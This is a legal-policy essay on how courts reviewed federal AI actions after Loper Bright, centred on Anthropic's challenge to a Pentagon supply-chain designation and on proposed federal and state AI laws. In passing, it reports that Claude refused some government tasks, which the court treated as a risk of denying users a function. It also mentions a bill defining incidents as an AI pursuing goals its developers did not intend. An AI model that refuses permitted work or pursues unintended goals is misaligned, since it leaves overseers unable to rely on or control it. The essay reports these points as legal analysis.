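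Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own account of the law points to different threats. Henderson also used the legislative history, which describes "nefarious actors". That history shows what worried Congress in 2018, when its examples were foreign suppliers. It is weaker evidence of how broadly the law applies, because laws often reach beyond the problem that prompted them. It helps most when the text allows two meanings, as Henderson thought this text did.

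### Interpretation and deference

*Loper Bright* requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, and the majority appears to have done so. CCIA, which dislikes the result, describes a detailed analysis of the wording, about ten pages long. The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" on separate questions that involve "assessments of national security", such as whether Claude's restrictions created a significant risk and whether a milder measure would be enough.

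*Loper Bright* permits that division. But the broad reading left the Pentagon with very little to prove, and the court deferred to it on most of the rest. Judge Friedman also combined a broad reading with deference when he upheld the listings of Hesai and DJI, although he read the statute behind those listings more narrowly than the Pentagon wanted.

The end of *Chevron* deference probably made no difference to the outcome. Courts did not usually apply *Chevron* to statutes that many agencies administer, and every agency head can use section 4713. If *Chevron* had applied, Henderson's concession that both meanings were possible would have favored the government.

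The government won because of deference that the judges supplied themselves, not because of an exemption for the military. The APA excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" from its definition of an agency, and it exempts military functions from the comment process, but neither exception covers a decision about which software to buy. Section 4713 lets the Agriculture Secretary, as well as the Defense Secretary, exclude a supplier on national security grounds, which illustrates Donohue's point about how many agencies now deal with national security. Congress did not exempt those decisions from review, but judges can apply the same deference whenever an agency invokes national security, even if no exception applies.

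### Contractors and the military

CCIA argues that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers in negotiations. Software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products. A company that wants to work for the Pentagon now has to consider whether an ordinary license term could lead to its exclusion, and it may learn of the decision only afterward. CCIA filed its brief alongside other trade associations whose members sell to the government, so it has a stake in the issue. The concern is still real, because the majority's definition contains no test for telling a dangerous restriction from a normal one. The agency need only find the risk significant and the exclusion necessary, and courts will review both findings deferentially.

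Many others took Anthropic's side, including former judges, retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic moral theologians. The government had one outside supporter, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) addresses Lin's decision, but its argument fits this case better. Thayer accepts that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thinks a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", and that this matters whether or not the supplier would commit sabotage.

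That is a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It is less clearly a reason to bar every contractor from using Claude in Pentagon work. A contractor that uses Claude to draft maintenance manuals, for example, creates no uncertainty about a weapons system. The majority answered that sorting safe uses from risky ones would take too long.

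The unpredictability argument has a similar gap. Language models are hard to predict whoever makes them, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Anthropic differed from them in that it had refused the contract term and the Pentagon no longer trusted it. The majority ended its opinion by observing that unexpected shutdowns and unconstrained models could both endanger national security, and that the President and the Secretary are responsible for weighing the two dangers.

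### The two courts side by side

| Issue | California court (section 3252) | D.C. Circuit (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What conduct counts | Covert acts such as sabotage | Any control that denies users a function, whatever the motive |
| Evidence of risk | Too thin; the Pentagon tests each new version and found no tampering | Ample; Claude had refused government tasks, and Anthropic retrains each version |
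| Milder measures | No sign that anyone considered them | A clean break was reasonable |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it in advance, and its absence mattered | Later notice was enough, and any error was harmless |
| Motive | Retaliation for public criticism, with a pretext | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld |

The first two rows follow from the statutes' wording, and the third partly does. Lin had to consider whether the Pentagon would miss a hidden flaw, while the D.C. Circuit only had to consider whether Anthropic's open restrictions could deny the military a function. An appeals court could uphold both decisions on those points without contradicting itself.

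The remaining disagreements are harder to reconcile. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's record "slim" and found no discussion of alternatives in it. The D.C. Circuit explained why Hegseth could prefer a clean break, but it had held in DJI's case in August that the reasons must be the agency's own. The D.C. Circuit may have had a fuller record than the district court, because its case included Hegseth's later refusal to reconsider, which may have supplied the explanation.

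The D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai on the notice issue only five weeks earlier. Hesai never saw the new evidence in time to answer it, whereas Anthropic received the Pentagon's materials and replied before the court ruled. But Hegseth had already announced his conclusion publicly, and a reply is less likely to persuade an official who has taken a public position. If a later exchange always cured the error, an agency would lose little by skipping the notice that Congress required. The Pentagon's claim of urgency was also weak because it gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, although barring a supplier from new contracts can be more urgent than removing software already in use.

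The speech rulings differ partly because the judges had different speech in mind. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for its long-standing views on AI safety. Lin was concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the final days of the dispute, and with a memo in which Michael counted that criticism as part of the risk. The timeline does not rule out retaliation for that criticism. Lin also required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The majority did not reach that step because it found no causal link.

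### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling. The conflict with Lin's ruling carries little weight by itself, because the conflicts that usually justify a full-court rehearing are with decisions of appeals courts or the Supreme Court. The importance of the question and the tension with *Hesai* are better grounds.

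The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court rarely rehears cases. But Democratic presidents appointed most of its active judges, and the statutory argument has already persuaded Henderson, a Republican appointee.

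On rehearing, the full court would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment and consider the case afresh, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges suspended it. If the court adopted Henderson's definition, the Pentagon could not use section 4713 against a supplier for openly enforcing its contract terms. If Anthropic won only on the notice issue, Hegseth could send the notice, wait 30 days and designate the company again, as the Pentagon can do with Hesai.

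If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The designation could also end without a court ruling, because a Secretary who reached an agreement with Anthropic or took a different view could withdraw it at any time. Section 4713 requires the agency head to review each determination every year.

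## What the cases imply for writing AI policy

*Loper Bright* clearly determined the outcome of only one of the federal actions on AI, the Food and Drug Administration's rule on laboratory tests. The others mostly either ended when an administration changed policy or were decided on evidence, procedure or the Constitution. Outside AI, new federal rules have done badly in court since the decision.

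### How new rules have fared

In *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2025), Robin Kundis Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas, studied decisions that cited the case between June 28 and December 27, 2024. There were more than 400, and the number passed 500 by February 2025. Craig examined all 28 from state courts, 10 from the Supreme Court and 111 from federal appeals courts, along with the 121 federal trial court decisions that discussed *Loper Bright* in some depth, according to the legal database Westlaw.

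Six lower-court decisions fully upheld a new rule against a direct challenge, while 31 blocked a rule, vacated it or sent it back to the agency, so agencies lost 83.8% of the time. Courts upheld 54 agency orders, which include permits and enforcement actions, and rejected 22 at least in part. Judges framed 18 disputes over new rules as questions about the agency's basic authority, compared with five disputes over orders. Craig reasons that orders usually carry out a statute day to day, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction.

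The 84% figure overstates the effect of *Loper Bright*. It counts decisions, so a rule that several courts blocked appears several times, as happened with the Education Department's 2024 rule on gender identity in schools. Some decisions were only temporary, and Craig thinks courts would have overturned many of the rules under *Chevron* anyway. The orders included many routine immigration, tax and benefits cases, which the government usually wins. The study also ended before Donald Trump returned to office, so it cannot show whether judges are as strict with deregulation.

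Even so, an agency that has only an old statute should expect a judge to question its authority over AI. It can base the rule on words in the statute that give it discretion, such as "necessary or appropriate", and tie each requirement to the statute's purpose. It can also state that the rest of the rule should stand if a court strikes down one part. Craig noticed that courts were reluctant to upset arrangements people had long relied on, which helps old interpretations but does little for a new AI rule.

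### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Speed | In court | Under a new president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule after notice and comment | Ten months for the model card repeal, plus drafting time | Open to every kind of challenge; fails if the statute does not cover the subject | Lasts until the agency completes another rulemaking, unless Congress cancels it |
| Interim final rule | Weeks once drafted | Needs good cause, unless a statute exempts the agency | Usually takes a new rule to undo; export rules can go as quickly as they came |
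| Order to one firm | As little as a day | Depends on the statute: courts can barely review an export letter, but have blocked some Pentagon listings | A successor can withdraw it at once |
| Procurement condition | Weeks or months | Strong when officials are choosing what to buy, weaker when they are punishing a supplier | Lasts as long as the contract |
| Voluntary agreement | Weeks or months | Little for a court to review | Nobody has to keep it |
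| Statute | Often years | Open mainly to constitutional challenges | Only Congress can repeal it, but a president can neglect to enforce it |

The choice also depends on whom the policy has to reach. Procurement conditions bind only companies that want federal business, and a voluntary framework affects only companies that join, which are likely to be the more careful ones. A testing duty meant to bind reckless developers therefore needs a rule or a statute.

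An order may be the only way to respond quickly enough to a sudden danger, and an agency can use one while it writes a rule. Commerce did this with Nvidia's chips in 2022. It did not follow its letter to Anthropic with a general rule on access to models, so other developers still have no published standard.

### The Congressional Review Act

A final rule is easiest to remove if the agency issues it near the end of a presidential term. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which the Senate can pass by simple majority if it acts within about 60 working days. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. If fewer than 60 working days remain in the session when the agency submits the rule, the next session gets a fresh period.

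Presidents seldom sign resolutions canceling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters mostly after the presidency changes parties. Congress used it to cancel more than a dozen Obama-era rules in 2017 and more than a dozen Biden-era actions in 2025.

Commerce took more than ten months to propose the reporting rule after Biden ordered it, and HHS took ten months to finalize its proposed model card rule. At that pace, a president who wants a rule to be safe from the next Congress has to order it by about the end of the second year in office, which is the end of 2026 for a president inaugurated in January 2025.

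The Act also covers interim final rules and much guidance, but not an order to one firm. Section 4821 does not exempt export controls from the Act. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will therefore have a new chance to cancel the model card repeal and the November rule on remote access to chips. Democrats will control both houses, but they would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

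When Congress cancels a rule, the agency faces a lasting bar on reissuing it in substantially the same form, so a new administration that wants its own version of a policy may prefer to repeal the old rule itself. If Congress had canceled the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, companies could have tried to use that bar to challenge the chip controls that BIS issued in 2026, though courts have hardly explored what "substantially the same" means.

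### Writing a statute for independent judges

Since *Loper Bright*, if Congress wants an agency rather than a judge to define a term, it has to say so. The Constitution still requires Congress to give the agency some guidance, known as an "intelligible principle", but this limit is loose. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the size of a multibillion-dollar fund for phone and internet service.

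A testing duty for the largest AI models might read:

> (a) A developer shall not release a covered model until it has tested the model for dangerous capabilities and given the Secretary the results.
>
> (b) A covered model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The Secretary may by rule raise or lower this number after finding in writing that the new number better identifies models that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or biological attack.
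>
> (c) The Secretary shall define "tested" and "dangerous capabilities" by rule. The Secretary shall issue the first rule within one year, after notice and comment. Until then, a developer may use any reasonable method that it has published.
>
> (d) The Secretary may delay a release for up to 30 days by written order. The order must identify the test result that justifies the delay and explain why milder measures would not be enough. The Secretary shall give the developer the unclassified evidence with the order.
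>
> (e) Sections 701 to 706 of title 5 apply to every rule and order under this section. The Secretary may not use any other law to delay a release because of a model's capabilities.

Subsections (b) and (c) determine who interprets the law. The first sentence of (c) limits a judge to checking that the Secretary stayed within the ordinary range of meaning of "tested" and gave good reasons. Without that sentence, a developer could argue that "tested" means any test at all, and the judge would have to choose the best reading. The number in (b) needs no interpretation, and the power to change it comes with a stated purpose that guides the Secretary and that a court can enforce.

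The findings required by subsection (d) make an order easier to challenge. The courts in Anthropic's two cases disagreed about how fully the Pentagon had to explain why milder measures would not be enough. Subsection (d) requires the order itself to include that explanation, which leaves a court less room to supply one. Each required finding also gives the government another way to lose a justified case on a technicality, so Congress should require few of them.

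The deadline in (c) makes it harder for the Secretary to drop the rule silently, as Commerce dropped the reporting rule, because a court can enforce a statutory deadline. Agencies still miss deadlines and lawsuits take time, so the last sentence of (c) lets the duty begin without a rule, even if a president refuses to issue one. A president could still decline to enforce the duty.

Subsection (e) responds to the June 2026 letter. The APA's review provisions would apply even if the subsection did not mention them. Its second sentence keeps the government, or at least the Secretary of Commerce, from avoiding that review by delaying a model under the export statute, which section 4821 exempts.

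### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, has several of these features. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts more duties on those with high revenue and AI spending. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of private auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The rules must all go through notice and comment, which makes the deadline ambitious.

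The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow". It is too narrow in one respect, because the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover them, although it requires the Under Secretary to take such advances into account. The sponsors' text also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably read this as the twelfth paragraph, but a company's lawyers could dispute that reading.

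The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage in one incident. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where Commerce would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that the evidence supports the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless Commerce made new ones. The developer could then challenge it in federal court in Washington under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

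Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026. But under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, so under the bill it could have imposed and lifted them without judicial review. A developer that thought an order was punishment for its public criticism would also have to wait for a final order before a court could hear that claim. This is the most serious flaw in the emergency provisions, and Congress could fix it by letting courts hear retaliation claims during the 45 days.

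The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way, which would get around section 4821. However, the clause covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress proposes a broader protection, with disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override, whatever authority the government uses.

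The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), would give developers less process. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from very expensive AI systems to be able to shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

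The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify what standard a court should apply. The APA's ordinary standards would probably apply, because a later statute displaces the APA only if it does so expressly. The definitions are a bigger worry, because the Secretary could redefine by rule which companies and systems the Act covers, but not what counts as an incident. That term includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe a catastrophe or an ordinary malfunction. A judge would have to decide what the term covers, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

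The two bills also differ on who inspects the models. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private auditors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should do this work until a private market exists, and should always keep the power to act itself. Private auditors are not agencies under the APA, so a developer could not use it to challenge a bad audit until Commerce acted on that audit. An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

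None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described consensus as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules to the bill on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 expire with this Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

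### State laws outside the APA

The APA governs only federal agencies, so states can regulate AI developers without following it. California does so through SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of catastrophic risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

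New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that states have rejected the strictest proposals and passed modest ones that resemble existing industry practice.

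These legislatures wrote the main duties, deadlines and penalties into the statutes, so companies have fewer agency interpretations to challenge. If a state agency does interpret one of these statutes, *Loper Bright* does not bind the state's courts. Craig found that state courts usually treat the decision as irrelevant to state administrative law. Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly condemned it, while courts in states that had already stopped deferring to agencies tended to approve of it.

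A new president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it. The FRONTIER Act would do so in three areas that form the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, but "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states adopt later, which would spare the existing laws, or obligations beyond the federal ones. The bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests the second meaning. Judges would have to decide, because the bill does not let Commerce settle the question.

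Preemption is also the main obstacle to agreement among supporters of federal regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing because it overrode so many state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to those three areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the narrower override, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as Trahan has proposed, though developers would then have to follow several sets of rules.

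### Whether strict review helps

Craig worries that *Loper Bright* may stop agencies from adapting twentieth-century statutes to new problems, and the laboratory test ruling is a good example. But later administrations ended more of the protective AI policies than judges did, including the reporting rule, the model cards and the AI Diffusion Rule. Agencies may also have held back rules they expected to lose in court, and a count of court decisions can't include rules that were never proposed.

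Judicial review has also protected companies from careless or vindictive officials, including Xiaomi, WuXi and, in California, Anthropic. These companies won mainly because of requirements that existed before 2024, such as honest reasons, adequate evidence and fair notice. Courts' independent interpretation of statutes protects companies less reliably. In Anthropic's other case, it led the majority to adopt the reading that gave the Pentagon more power.

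Some administrative lawyers argue that strict review pushes presidents toward requests, letters and private deals. The voluntary framework partly supports this argument, because no existing statute clearly lets an agency license AI models and *Loper Bright* makes it riskier to claim that one does. But the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, before the decision. Fear of judicial review also cannot explain Commerce's letter to Anthropic, because the department could have issued a public rule under the same export statute without taking comments or facing ordinary review. Speed, secrecy and room to bargain better explain why it chose a private letter.

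Weakening review of ordinary rules would therefore do little to discourage officials from sending letters that courts already cannot review. Congress would do more by giving agencies a quick, limited emergency power that requires evidence and allows a prompt hearing before a judge, and by ending the exemptions that let officials avoid it.
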